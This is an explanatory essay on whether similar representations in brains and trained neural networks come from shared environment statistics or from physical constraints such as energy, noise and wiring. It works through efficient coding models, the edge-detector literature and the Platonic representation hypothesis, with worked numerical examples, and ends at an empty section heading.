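# Physical Constraints and Environment Statistics as Causes of Similar Representations in Brains and AI Systems

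## Two explanations of why brains and artificial networks resemble each other

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units with adjustable connections. Engineers train it by giving it examples, measuring its errors and changing each connection slightly in the direction that reduces them. Some early designs borrowed from brain research, but the connection strengths come from training and are not copied from an animal. Even so, the activity inside trained networks often looks like the activity neuroscientists record in brains.

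The best-known case is the edge detector. In the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the primary visual cortex of cats, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. They found cells that fire most when a bar or edge appears at a particular place and angle. Image-recognition networks develop something similar. Each unit in the first layer responds to a small patch of the image through a filter, a grid of pixel weights that start out random. In AlexNet, the image classifier that started the current wave of deep learning in 2012, training turned many of these filters into striped patterns at various angles, which respond strongly to edges that run along their stripes. AlexNet was trained only to label photographs correctly.

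One explanation is that brains and artificial networks learn from inputs with similar structure. Photographs and the scenes in front of a cat both consist largely of surfaces with borders, so detecting edges is useful to a system that learns from either. The other explanation is that the resemblance comes from limits on the system. A brain has limited energy and limited room for wiring, and edge detectors describe a scene efficiently because any one scene activates only a few of them.

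A representation is the pattern of activity by which a brain or network encodes an input. Researchers judge it by what information they can decode from it and by which inputs produce similar activity. Environment statistics are the regularities in the inputs a system receives, such as which things occur, how often, and together with what. A constraint is a limit on the system itself or a demand on its resources, such as energy, wiring, noise, the number of units, or the width of a channel. The objective is the quantity that training or evolution improves, such as recognition accuracy. Representational convergence occurs when separately formed systems come to represent the same inputs in similar ways, and the two explanations differ over what causes it.

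### The general form of a normative model

A normative model explains a neural structure as the best solution to a stated objective under stated constraints and environment statistics. Yang and Wang (2020), in *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*, describe trained networks in this way: training improves an objective within the space of models that the architecture allows, and the number of neurons and the economy of wiring are among the constraints. A general formula is

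θ* = argmin over θ of { E[ L(x; θ, A, σ) ] + λ C(θ) }, with x drawn from p

Here θ stands for all the adjustable connections and x for an input. The distribution p gives the frequency of each input, so it represents the environment statistics. L is the task loss, which expresses the objective by penalizing wrong answers, and E averages it over inputs and noise. A is the architecture (how many units there are and which may connect to which), and σ is the noise level. C measures resource use, either energy or wire length. Energy use is also an average over inputs, because activity depends on the input. The weight λ sets how much extra error is acceptable for each unit of C saved. The solution θ* is the model's prediction, which is compared with the brain.

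The resemblance comes from p under the environment explanation, and from λC, A and σ under the constraint explanation. A shared objective L, such as recognising objects, can also produce a resemblance, but it belongs to neither explanation. The formula leaves out how a system reaches the minimum. Most networks reach it by back-propagation, which computes how each connection contributed to the error. Yang and Wang report that this is biologically unrealistic because each connection would need precise information about connections further downstream.

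Networks with and without constraints differ in degree, because ordinary networks are already trained with weak versions of the constraint terms. Engineers often add λ times the sum of the squared connection weights to the loss, which helps the network perform well on new examples. Many also use dropout, which silences a random share of the units at each training step. Yang and Wang loosely compare dropout to the noise of spiking neurons.

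Edge detectors show how the terms work together. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field searched for a set of basic patterns whose weighted sums would rebuild every one of the small patches they took from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. Principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the mutually perpendicular patterns that capture the most variance, gives patterns that spread over the whole patch, most of which resemble no known cell in the cortex. Olshausen and Field instead penalized the use of many patterns at once. The resulting patterns were confined to a small area, oriented at an angle and tuned to one scale of detail, which are the three properties of the edge-detecting "simple cells" in the cortex.

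This result does not clearly favour the constraint explanation, even though the photographs alone did not determine the patterns, because the added penalty can be interpreted in two ways. It can represent the energy that active neurons use, or the fact that any one scene has only a few of the many possible causes. Minimising error plus a penalty on activity is mathematically the same as finding the most probable causes when each cause is usually absent, so the term can belong to either C or p.

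An example with a single unit shows how easily the two trade places. Suppose a signal varies in the environment with standard deviation s, and a unit transmits it with added noise of standard deviation σ. The unit spends power P on the signal, at a price of λ per unit of power. The best linear estimate of the signal from the unit's activity then has a mean squared error of s²σ²/(P + σ²). Minimising this error plus λP gives

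P/σ² = s/(σ√λ) − 1

whenever the right-hand side is positive, and a silent unit otherwise. If s/(σ√λ) is 3, the best signal-to-noise ratio is 2. Doubling s raises it to 5. So does cutting λ to a quarter. Someone who has only a recording of the unit's signal-to-noise ratio cannot tell a more variable world from cheaper energy. This is a failure of identifiability, the question whether the data could tell apart two explanations, and one remedy is to measure the environment or the limits independently.

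### The brain's limits in figures

The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but accounts for about 20% of its resting energy use. Most of the brain's signalling energy goes to pumping sodium ions back out of cells. In *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012) added up these ion flows for the cortex. They estimated that 50% of signalling energy goes to the receptors on the receiving side of synapses (the junctions between neurons), 21% to spikes (the electrical pulses that neurons send to one another), and 20% to keeping cells at their resting voltage. Synapses use 59% when the release and recycling of transmitter are included. These figures come from a simple model of rat cortex in which neurons fire four times a second on average, not from direct measurements. An estimate from 2001 gave spikes 47% because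 it assumed, from work on the squid giant axon, that a spike lets in four times the minimum amount of sodium. In mammalian cortical neurons, a spike lets in only about 24% more than the minimum. The review *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* adds that the older estimates may have understated the energy used to recycle vesicles, the small packets from which a synapse releases its transmitter.

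The choice of C depends on how the brain's energy use divides between spikes and synapses. If spikes use the most energy, a modeller should penalise a unit's output. If synapses do, the penalty should apply nearer the unit's input, and modellers use the preactivation, which is the summed input before the unit applies its activation function. *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (Levy and Calvert, 2021) instead divides energy use between computation and communication. Levy and Calvert also estimate that a neuron's computation uses about 10⁸ times the physical minimum energy, so a limited energy supply does not mean that the brain works near that minimum.

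Chklovskii, Schikorski and Stevens (2002), in *Wiring Optimization in Cortical Circuits*, calculated what share of the cortex's volume axons and dendrites, the output and input cables of neurons, should fill. Thicker cables carry signals faster and with less loss, but they take up room and push everything further apart. They found that conduction delay, signal loss, cable length and synapse density each reach their best value, with the others held fixed, when wire fills 3/5 of the volume. The share they measured in three regions of mouse cortex did not differ significantly from that. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* reports similar shares for mouse and cat, with axons and dendrites each filling about a third of the volume. The 3/5 calculation explains the amount of wire, but it does not use the statistics of the environment or predict what the neurons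 represent.

Synapses are also unreliable. Sedigh-Sarvestani, Palmer and Contreras (2019), in *Thalamocortical synapses in the cat visual system in vivo*, recorded simultaneously from cells in the thalamus, which relays signals from the eye, and from the cells they connect to in the primary visual cortex of living cats. Across 36 connected pairs, an average of 37% of thalamic spikes produced no detectable response in the receiving cell, ranging from 7.4% to 56% for single pairs. Because the electrode was at the cell body, this count may include signals cancelled by simultaneous inhibition as well as failures to release transmitter. *Noisy Synaptic Conductance* gives the probability of release as 0.2 to 0.8 at central synapses, with experiments in living animals towards the low end. It is unclear whether this noise is strictly a limit. In the simulations of Sedigh-Sarvestani and colleagues,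 variable synapses made cortical cells fire more, and they conclude that the variability has a function. If so, σ is partly a result of evolution, and a model that takes it as given treats what is partly an outcome as a fixed constraint.

The most commonly quoted figure for a narrow channel comes from the eye. Kim, Mahroo and colleagues (2021), in *Retinal Ganglion Cells*, count about 120 million rods and 6 million cones in the human retina, against around 1.2 million ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. That is roughly 105 receptors per fibre. These counts are uncertain. *Human photoreceptor topography* (1990) found an average of 4.6 million cones in eight retinas, and Webvision, an online textbook on the retina, lists optic nerve counts from about 565,000 to 1.2 million, the lowest of which would double the ratio. The ratio also varies across the retina. *Reconciling Color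 Vision Models With Midget Ganglion Cell Receptive Fields* reports about three ganglion cells per cone at the fovea, the centre of gaze, and the bottleneck (a stage with far less capacity than those around it) lies in the periphery.

### How researchers measure resemblance

Two methods are in common use, and both begin by presenting the same images to an animal or person and to a network.

To compare similarity matrices, researchers compute how different the patterns of activity are for each pair of images, which gives 4,950 values for 100 images. They make one table of these values for the brain and one for the network, then correlate the two. The tables agree if the pairs of images that produce similar activity in the brain also do so in the network, so researchers don't need to match individual neurons to units.

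The other method is linear prediction. For each recorded neuron, researchers fit a weighted sum of the network's units to the neuron's responses to some of the images, then test it on the remaining images. The accuracy of these predictions is called the network's brain predictivity. Yang and Wang describe a classic 2014 study in which Daniel Yamins and colleagues trained thousands of image networks with different architectures to categorise objects, then used them to predict responses in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system. Networks that categorised objects more accurately also predicted the neurons' responses better. V4, an earlier visual area, matched the networks' middle layers best.

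The two scores can disagree. A fitted sum can give zero weight to units that do not improve the prediction, so a network may represent many features that the brain lacks and still predict the brain well. In a similarity matrix, those extra features change the distances between images and lower the score.

Neither score can identify a cause, because each is calculated only from the final activity, which p, λ, A and σ have all affected. The networks in the 2014 study were trained on one kind of task with natural-looking images, and their success may mean that performing well on such images requires a brain-like solution. But they were also all convolutional, meaning that each unit receives input only from a small neighbourhood and the same weights repeat across the image. That design was itself inspired by the physiology of the visual system, so it may explain some of the resemblance. The same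 doubt applies to edge detectors. A first-layer filter in a convolutional network covers only a few pixels, so engineers built in the first of the three properties of simple cells, and training had to produce only the other two.

### What each explanation predicts for AI systems

Large AI systems train on photographs, video and text that people made, so they share much of our environment statistics, but their physical constraints are different. The metabolic energy needed to maintain synapses or activity patterns is irrelevant on ordinary processors, as *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints* (2026) notes. Computing hardware does have a similar energy problem, because moving data takes far more energy than computing with it. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites estimates of about 20 femtojoules to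 add two 32-bit numbers and about 1.3 nanojoules to fetch them from memory, some 64,000 times as much. Unless engineers include this energy use in the loss, it doesn't directly affect which inputs the network treats as alike, though it does limit how large a network they can afford.

If environment statistics cause the resemblance, an artificial network should represent the world much as people do, and more closely as it learns more about the world. The Platonic representation hypothesis and the natural abstraction hypothesis are two versions of this idea. The network's representations should differ from people's where its data differ from theirs, for instance if it has read about objects but never received an image of one. Penalizing the network's energy use should change little beyond its accuracy.

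The constraint explanation predicts that brains and artificial networks will differ even when they learn from identical data. A network with no energy limit on its activity can keep distinctions that a brain would drop, and spread its code over many more units. The resemblance should therefore weaken as systems grow and their remaining limits loosen, and return when someone imposes a limit. *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks* provides some support for the last prediction. In that study, recurrent networks trained to save energy learned to predict and inhibit their upcoming input, as brains are thought to do.

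Both explanations may well be partly right. When λ is zero, many different settings of the connections often reach the same task loss, so even a small penalty can determine which one the network learns. The environment and the objective would then determine which distinctions a system has to make, while the physical limits would determine how those distinctions are arranged in its activity. If so, an AI system without those limits would do well on linear prediction of brain activity but worse on comparisons of similarity matrices.

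An experiment can decide between the two explanations by changing one factor and holding the other fixed. A researcher can train the same architecture on the same images for the same objective, once with λ at zero and once above it, and compare each result with the brain. Then the researcher can keep λ fixed and change p, say by removing all vertical edges from the images. These comparisons are hard to do cleanly because raising λ above zero usually lowers accuracy. Accuracy and brain predictivity are correlated, so the networks need to match in accuracy before a difference between them means much. The result may also depend on settings such as the learning rate, and Yang and Wang ask modellers to document any such dependence.

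The full design has four conditions: natural and altered images, each with and without the physical constraint. If brain-like structure appears in both natural-image conditions and nowhere else, that would point to the environment as the cause. If it appears in both conditions with the constraint and nowhere else, that would point to the constraint. If it appears only when natural images and the constraint are combined, it needs both. If it appears in all four conditions, the cause is probably something that never varied, such as the objective or the architecture.

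## What efficient coding theory predicts from statistics and limits together

Efficient coding is the theory that sensory neurons carry as much useful information as their limits allow. Because information has an exact definition, a theorist can compare the effects of inputs and constraints by holding the inputs fixed, changing a limit, and recalculating the best code.

### Redundancy and the cost of an impulse

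In *Some informational aspects of visual perception*, Attneave (1954) tested how well people could predict a simple picture of an ink bottle on a desk. He divided the picture into 4,000 cells, each white, brown or black. Six people guessed the colour of one cell after another, trying again until they were right. Blind guessing would produce about 4,000 errors, but each person made only 13 to 26. Attneave estimated that the picture held 34 to 156 bits of information out of a possible 6,340, so at least 97.5% of its capacity was redundant. He expected errors where the colour changed, especially where an outline changed direction, and most occurred in those places. He proposed that perception removes some of this redundancy and describes the scene more compactly.

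In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, Barlow (1961) applied the idea to nerve fibres, which he assumed were noiseless and either fired or stayed silent in each short interval. The capacity of a set of fibres is the most information they could carry, given their number and average firing rate, and redundancy is the share of that capacity that the actual messages leave unused. He hypothesised that sensory relays recode their input to use fewer impulses on average, with few for common messages and more for rare ones, while losing little information.

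His smallest example has two input fibres, A and B, and two output fibres. In each interval, neither input fires, A fires alone, B fires alone, or both fire. There are 24 reversible ways to pair these four events with the four possible outputs. If neither input fires 90% of the time, both fire 5%, A alone 4% and B alone 1%, copying the inputs takes an average of 0.15 impulses per interval. The code that uses the fewest impulses takes an average of 0.11, with none for the most common event and two for the rarest. One output fibre then fires exactly when A and B differ, which neither input fibre signals on its own.

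The difference detector appears only when the events have unequal frequencies and using fewer impulses is better. All 24 codes carry the same information, so if the number of impulses did not matter, the frequencies would give no reason to prefer one. If the four events were equally common, every code would use one impulse per interval on average, so saving impulses would give no reason either. Barlow also noted that the code reflects only how the events rank by frequency, so it cannot show which of the environments with that ranking the animal lives in.

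### A fly neuron and the contrasts around it

In a single neuron, the prediction is a curve. Suppose a cell's response can lie anywhere between 0 and R, with the same amount of noise at every level. It carries the most information when it uses all its levels equally often. If p(s) is the frequency of contrast s in the environment, the slope of the response curve at s must then be R × p(s), which gives

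response to s = R × (share of contrasts below s)

The predicted response curve is steep where contrasts are common and flat where they are rare. Laughlin (1981), in *A simple coding procedure enhances a neuron's information capacity*, compared this prediction with the responses of a class of neurons in the fly's compound eye that receive signals directly from the photoreceptors. Their response curve approximately matched the cumulative distribution of contrasts in natural scenes.

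The comparison is strong because the distribution came from the scenes, not from the neuron. The limit R only scales the curve, so the environment statistics determine its shape. This holds only if noise is equal at all response levels. If noise is larger at high responses, the best code uses those levels less often, and the slope becomes proportional to p(s) times the noise at that level. A curve that follows the natural distribution is therefore evidence about the neuron's noise as well as the contrasts around the fly.

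### Prediction in the retina

Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, and so do successive moments, so a cell can save capacity by sending only what its surroundings do not already predict, which is called predictive coding. Price and Gavornik (2022), in *Efficient Temporal Coding in the Early Visual System*, work through an example with four letters, A to D. All are equally common, but each is followed by the next one in the cycle 70% of the time. A plain code takes 2 bits per letter. A code that uses 1 bit for the expected letter and 2 or 3 bits for the others takes 1.5 on average. If the letters came in random order, the same code would average 2.25 bits, more than the plain one, because its efficiency depends on the statistics of the environment it was designed for.

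Most retinal ganglion cells compare the light at the centre of a small region with the light around it, and they respond weakly to uniform areas and steady light. In a 1982 paper on inhibition in the retina, Srinivasan, Laughlin and Dubs proposed that the surround predicts the signal at the centre from a weighted average of neighbouring receptors, and that the cell subtracts this prediction. The cell can then use its whole response range for the small remainder, which protects fine detail from noise that enters later.

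Subtracting the prediction makes sense only when the incoming signal is fairly clean. Atick (1992) points out in *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?* that redundancy is what separates signal from noise, so a system with noisy input should keep some of it. On this reasoning, Srinivasan and colleagues predicted that the inhibitory surround should weaken in dim light, and they confirmed it in the fly. How much redundancy to keep can be calculated using just two channels.

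### The best filter for two noisy channels

Take two independent channels, numbered i = 1 and 2. Channel i carries a signal of variance Sᵢ. Input noise of variance N arrives with the signal, the system multiplies both by a gain gᵢ, and output noise of variance σ² joins afterwards:

output = gᵢ × (signal + input noise) + output noise

All the signals and noises are Gaussian. The power spent on channel i is pᵢ = gᵢ²(Sᵢ + N), and the constraint is that p₁ + p₂ equals a fixed total P. The information a channel carries is half the logarithm of its total output variance divided by the part that is noise. Writing aᵢ = N/(Sᵢ + N) for the share of noise in the channel's input, this is

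Iᵢ = ½ log₂ [ (pᵢ + σ²) / (aᵢpᵢ + σ²) ]

At the best division of power, moving a little from one channel to the other gains nothing, so the slope of Iᵢ with respect to pᵢ must be the same in both. Leaving out common factors, the condition is that

(1 − aᵢ) / [ (pᵢ + σ²)(aᵢpᵢ + σ²) ]

has the same value for both channels. The gains follow from gᵢ² = pᵢ/(Sᵢ + N).

Suppose the signal variances are 16 and 1, the output noise is 1 and the total power is 10. Without input noise, a₁ and a₂ are both zero, and the condition gives each channel a power of 5. The gains are then √(5/16) = 0.56 for the strong channel and √5 = 2.24 for the weak one, which is four times as large. With an input noise variance of 1, the condition becomes 15p₂² + 86p₂ − 265 = 0, so p₂ = 2.22 and the gains are 0.68 and 1.05. With a variance of 4, it becomes 3p₂² + 12.4p₂ − 29 = 0, so p₂ = 1.67 and the gains are 0.65 and 0.58.

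| Input noise variance | Power, strong channel | Power, weak channel | Weak gain ÷ strong gain | Neighbour's weight ÷ own weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.00 | −0.60 |
| 1 | 7.78 | 2.22 | 1.56 | −0.22 |
| 4 | 8.33 | 1.67 | 0.89 | +0.06 |

The last column gives the result in terms of receptors. Two neighbouring receptors with a variance of 8.5 each and a correlation of 0.88 have these two channels: their sum has variance 16 and their difference has variance 1 (both scaled by 1/√2). Applying the two gains and then converting back to one output per receptor changes neither the information nor the total power. Without input noise, each output subtracts 60% of the neighbour's signal from its own receptor's signal, which is the inhibitory surround. With an input noise variance of 4, each output instead adds a little of the neighbour's signal. Four fifths of the weak channel's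 input is then noise, so amplifying it mostly amplifies noise, and averaging the two receptors works better.

The environment statistics are the same in all three rows, but the filter changes from sharpening differences to smoothing them. The signal variances alone are not enough to predict which of these a retina would do.

Atick and Joseph Redlich applied the same reasoning to whole images in the early 1990s. The channels are spatial frequencies, from broad shading to fine texture, and in natural scenes the finer channels carry less power. The best filter boosts fine detail up to the point where noise dominates and suppresses it beyond that. In a review of his own work, Atick reports that this approach successfully predicted retinal processing in space, time and colour, and the prediction was specific enough that measurements could have contradicted it. For the retina, the approach required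 only one image statistic, the correlation between pairs of points. Atick expected the cortex to require more.

### What the shape of a filter can reveal

Multiplying both signal variances and the input noise variance by the same factor k does not change the noise shares aᵢ, so the best division of power stays the same too. Both gains fall by a factor of √k, which leaves their ratio unchanged. The shape of the filter therefore reveals only the ratio of signal to noise. For example, signal variances of 16 and 1 with an input noise variance of 4 give a gain ratio of 0.89, and so do signal variances of 64 and 4 with an input noise variance of 16.

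A researcher who finds a ratio of 0.89 where a colleague found 1.56 therefore has at least three possible explanations. Starting from the middle row of the table, the input noise could have risen from 1 to 4. Or the receptors could be the same and the contrasts in the environment half as large, giving signal variances of 4 and 0.25. The result also depends on P relative to σ², so cutting the total power from 10 to about 1.14, with the original signals and an input noise of 1, also gives 0.89. The researcher cannot tell from the filter's shape whether the noise, the environment or the energy supply changed.

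Absolute gains help somewhat, because they change when environmental signals and noise are scaled together. But experimenters usually record responses in units such as spikes per second, so they also need the output noise in those units.

It is also unclear whether input noise counts as a statistic of the environment or a physical limit. Photons arrive at random moments, so some of the noise is already in the light before it reaches the eye, and in that sense it is part of the environment. The rest comes from the receptors, and the calculation uses only the total.

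*Phase transitions in when feedback is useful* (Boominathan and Pitkow, 2021) finds a similar limit in a model where a brain tracks a changing quantity from noisy observations. The brain sends a prediction down to the sensory level, which sends back the difference between the prediction and the observation. Both messages pick up noise and use energy, which the model penalizes. For each message, the noise variance and the energy penalty affect whether sending is worthwhile only through their product, which the paper calls the noise cost. If sending a message is worthwhile with noise variance 2 and penalty 1, it is also worthwhile with noise variance 1 and penalty 2, other things being equal. Two constraints can therefore be as hard to tell apart as a constraint and the environment.

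Their results also show that a limited energy supply alone does not guarantee predictive coding. Sending predictions helps only if the downward channel has a lower noise cost than the upward one. As the upward cost rises from zero, with the downward cost small and fixed, the best strategy goes from sending observations alone to predictive coding, back to observations alone, and finally to silence. Making the world more predictable can also shift the best strategy from silence to observations alone, and then to predictive coding.

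### Sharp transitions when the weight on energy changes

The filters above change smoothly with noise. In other models the best network changes its organisation abruptly. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Energy–Information Trade-off Induces Continuous and Discontinuous Phase Transitions in Lateral Predictive Coding*, studied a single layer of units that predict and cancel one another's input. Each unit's activity is its input minus what the other units predict:

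xᵢ = sᵢ − Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ

The energy E is the average of the summed squared activities. The information term S is −log det(I + W), where W is the table of connection weights, and it measures how far apart the network keeps the responses to slightly different inputs. The best network minimises

F = E − TS

T sets the weight on information relative to energy, and is a "temperature" only in the mathematical sense. Every input has variance 1 and every pair of inputs has the same correlation c, so the inputs give no unit a special role.

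At high T, the best network has equal connections, matching its uniform inputs. Below a critical value of T, the connections become unequal and form a ring in which unit 1 inhibits unit 2 most strongly, unit 2 inhibits unit 3, and so on. For five units with a correlation of 0.8, this happens at T ≈ 1.18, and the weights change continuously from there. At T ≈ 0.14, the best network jumps to a different type, in which excitation and inhibition largely cancel for most units. Huang and colleagues note that real circuits also have one-way connections and balanced excitation, though the resemblance is qualitative and the model is linear.

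Because the inputs are uniform, the ring is not copied from the environment. It comes from the trade-off between energy and information, and chance decides the order of the units. But the environment still affects where the change happens. For three or more units the critical value is

T = 2(√(1 + (N − 1)c) + (N − 1)√(1 − c))² / N²

with N now the number of units. For five units this gives about 1.66 at a correlation of 0.5, against 1.18 at 0.8. At T = 1.4 the first environment produces one-way wiring and the second produces uniform wiring. So a researcher who finds the ring could attribute it to a lower T or to weaker correlations in the input. With only two units, the correlation also decides the manner of the change, which is gradual below c = 2/3 and abrupt above it.

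Whether a network represents a regularity in its environment can also depend on the form of its energy cost. Huang, Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Discontinuous phase transitions of feature detection in lateral predictive coding*, hid one non-Gaussian signal among Gaussian ones with the same variance and no correlations. A network with a squared energy cost cannot find the signal, because that cost depends only on variances and correlations, which do not reveal it. When the cost was changed to the sum of absolute activities, a single unit came to respond to the hidden signal, and the best network switched abruptly between three types as the trade-off changed.

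Even when the inputs, the energy measure and the information level are fixed, they may not determine the network. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Response time of lateral predictive coding and benefits of modular structures*, searched 600 times for the best ten-unit network on one such problem. Of these searches, 138 reached the same minimum energy, but with different wiring. The 138 networks detected the hidden signal equally well but settled at different speeds after an input. Adding a demand for speed to the search did not raise the energy. The problem largely determined the representation but not the wiring, which is one reason to compare brains and networks by their activity.

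### Many learning rules, one kind of receptive field

Edge detectors are the strongest evidence in this literature for the environment. Olshausen and Field obtained them from natural images with a penalty on activity, but other researchers obtained them with other objectives and learning rules. Brito and Gerstner (2016), in *Nonlinear Hebbian Learning as a Unifying Principle in Receptive Field Formation*, explained why. In Hebbian learning, a connection strengthens when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. Brito and Gerstner showed that sparse coding (in its one-unit form), independent component analysis and several models of synaptic change all reduce to one rule:

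change in w ∝ x × f(w·x)

Here x is the input, w the weights, and f a function that differs between models. Applying the rule amounts to searching for the weights that maximise the average of F(w·x), where F is the integral of f.

Brito and Gerstner tried ten curves f, and the opposite of each, on patches of natural images. Seven of the ten gave localised, oriented filters, and the opposites of those seven gave random patterns. Of the other three, the linear curve gave no selective filters, and the symmetric ones gave localised filters without orientation. On natural images, an oriented filter produces mostly small outputs and a few very large ones. About half of all curves f reward such long-tailed outputs, and the rest reward the opposite, so a model builder has about an even chance of getting edge detectors without considering energy. They conclude that neither sparse activity nor an excess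 of units is necessary for localised filters.

In Brito and Gerstner's version, Olshausen and Field's penalty on activity corresponds to the curve that relates a neuron's input to its firing rate. Choosing a penalty amounts to choosing one of many curves that all favour edges.

But the images in these tests had already been whitened, which equalises the power of the channels. Whitening is the filter in the first row of the table above, and it is best only when there is no input noise. Brito and Gerstner attribute the receptive fields to the input statistics together with the preprocessing. Their tests varied the learning rule but not the noise or the penalty on energy use.

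In 2011, Yan Karklin and Eero Simoncelli trained a population of model neurons to carry as much information as possible about natural images, with noise at the input and output and a penalty on firing. The filters became centre-surround, like those of the retina, and formed separate groups for light and dark spots. When they removed the noise, the same method gave localised, oriented filters like those of the visual cortex. The images and the objective were the same, so the noise determined which part of the visual system the model resembled.

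Na Young Jun, Greg Field and John Pearson (2021) found a similar but finer effect. Retinal cells that signal light spots and cells that signal dark ones each cover the visual field in a regular grid. In their model, the best arrangement of the two grids switched between aligned and offset depending on the detector noise and the statistics of the images. So although different learning rules can lead to the same representation, a difference in noise level can change it.

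### Doubts about the objective

All these results take information as the objective, but Barlow later doubted that the brain compresses. *Redundancy reduction revisited* (Barlow, 2001) notes that the primary visual cortex alone probably has about 500 times as many neurons as the two optic nerves have fibres. Capacity probably grows between the eye and the cortex, so redundancy must grow too. Barlow also argues that compressed codes are bad for learning how often things happen. Ten neurons that are each on or off can label 1,024 situations, but each neuron takes part in many of them, so no single place in the brain can count one situation alone. In a simple model, reliable counting took about as many units as there were situations. He still held that the brain must discover the regularities in its input, but no longer that it does so to use fewer channels.

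Price and Gavornik make the related objection that information theory treats all information alike, although a frog needs to know about flies more than about most other things.

A modeller who assumes the wrong objective can mistake its effects for those of a constraint. Suppose a cell ignores fine detail because the animal has no use for it. A modeller who assumes that all information is useful will have to add input noise or a tighter power limit to reproduce the cell's filter, and will then conclude that the noise or power limit caused it. Being free to add constraints also lets a modeller choose them to reproduce a known result.

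### When statistics and limits can be separated

The most direct way to get a real prediction from the theory is to measure the statistics and limits independently. In the two-channel case, someone who measures the signal variances with a camera, the input noise from the receptors, and the available power has no parameters left to adjust when predicting the filter. Laughlin came close to this with the fly, since he measured the contrasts separately.

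Experiments can also separate the effects of statistics and limits within one animal, because switching it to a new set of images leaves its wiring and energy supply the same, at least for the first few minutes. Price and Gavornik cite evidence that retinal filters adapt quickly to new image statistics in the direction that makes them more efficient. Changing the light level is less informative because dimming the scene reduces the signal and makes the photon noise larger relative to it, so the environment and the noise change together.

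A response curve or filter recorded at one light level in one environment will not separate the effects of environment statistics from those of physical limits. A discontinuous transition may help by ruling out smooth explanations, such as a gradual change in gain, but a researcher still can't tell from the jump whether T or the correlation changed.

Researchers who train an artificial network to save energy mostly avoid the identifiability problem, because they set the inputs, the noise and the penalty on energy use themselves. The problem returns if they claim that the brain has the same structure for the same reason, because the brain's inputs, noise and energy constraints have to be measured, and some are known only roughly.

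## Arguments that a shared world is enough

Efficient coding makes predictions only when given a noise level or a power limit. Several newer arguments use neither, and try to explain representational convergence by the world that different systems learn about or the tasks they face in it. Each still relies on an assumption about the systems themselves, without which its conclusion is weaker.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

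Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained with different objectives on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of objects. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are different shadows of the same events.

Huh and colleagues propose three pressures towards convergence. Each task a network must solve rules out some representations, so fewer remain possible for networks that solve many tasks. Larger networks can get closer to the best representation, if there is one, while small networks reach different approximations to it. Deep networks also tend to find simple ways of fitting their data, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to grow with network size.

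The pressure from size conflicts with the constraint explanation, which predicts that representations become less similar as limits loosen. The pressure from simplicity is more like a constraint. It comes partly from weight penalties and dropout, which correspond to C and σ in a normative model, although Huh and colleagues think that deep networks tend toward simple solutions even without them.

Without that preference for simplicity, two networks can learn the same task perfectly from the same data and still differ in which inputs they represent as similar. Suppose a linear network must multiply one input feature by 4 and another by 1, and has a layer of two units between input and output. It can multiply the first feature by 4 before that layer, by 4 after it, or by 2 each time. All three versions produce identical outputs, so the data and the task don't determine which one the network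 learns. But if we measure the similarity of two inputs by the dot product of their activities in the middle layer, the first feature counts 16 times as much as the second in the first version, equally in the second, and 4 times as much in the third. A penalty on the sum of squared weights favors the third version, where the sum is 10, over the other two, where it is 19.

For one family of networks, Huh and colleagues derive the similarities themselves. Their idealised world is a sequence of separate events. Each event produces exactly one observation in each kind of data, and no two events produce the same one. A contrastive learner receives pairs of observations, some of which occurred close together in time while the rest are random, and it learns to tell the two kinds apart. It gives each observation a vector f and uses the dot product of two vectors to estimate the log odds that the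 pair occurred together. The best estimate is

f(a)·f(b) = log [ P(a,b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + constant

P(a,b) is the frequency of a and b among nearby pairs, and P(a) and P(b) are their individual frequencies. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information of a and b, which measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. If P(a) and P(b) are both 0.1 and P(a,b) is 0.04, the pair occurs four times as often as it would by chance. Because observations match events one to one, these frequencies are the same for images, text and the events behind them. An image learner and a text learner therefore arrive at the same similarities, apart from the constant, and the derivation makes no assumptions about energy, noise or wiring.

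The argument does need the world to be smooth enough for vectors to reproduce these similarities, and a clock that alternates between ticks and tocks fails this condition. Suppose "nearby" means at the same moment or one step either side, so that each tick is near itself and two tocks. The pointwise mutual information is then −0.58 bits for tick with tick and for tock with tock, and 0.42 bits for tick with tock. The squared distance between two vectors equals the sum of their self-similarities minus twice their similarity to each other, which is −2 here. A squared distance cannot be negative, so no network of any size can represent this clock as the formula requires.

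The learner's own properties matter in two more ways. Its vectors need enough dimensions, because with too few it can only approximate the similarities. What counts as "nearby" also depends on how long the learner keeps an observation to pair with another. If one learner pairs events a second apart and another pairs events a minute apart, P(a,b) differs between them even though they observe the same world.

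The one-to-one assumption is the least realistic, because observations often lose information. Touch conveys an object's shape but not its colour, and Huh and colleagues note that an image cannot easily convey the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that in such cases two representations can agree only up to a limit set by the information the inputs share and by each model's capacity. In their measurements, agreement between vision and language models rose with competence but reached only 0.16 out of a maximum of 1.

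Two systems with the same sensors can learn the same similarities between events even if those sensors can't tell every event apart. If an eye and a camera both fail to distinguish two events, for example, both learners will merge them. The similarities they learn then describe the sensor data, which may differ from the events in the world. So when an image network resembles a visual cortex, part of the reason may be that both receive light from a scene through a lens.

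Huh and colleagues also suggest causes of convergence that have little to do with reality. Researchers often aim for human-like reasoning, and designs succeed partly because they suit the available computing hardware, a shared physical constraint. Huh and colleagues add that systems built for narrow tasks may rely on shortcuts largely detached from reality, and that these shortcuts will matter more if energy and computing power limit further growth.

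### Information that survives at a distance

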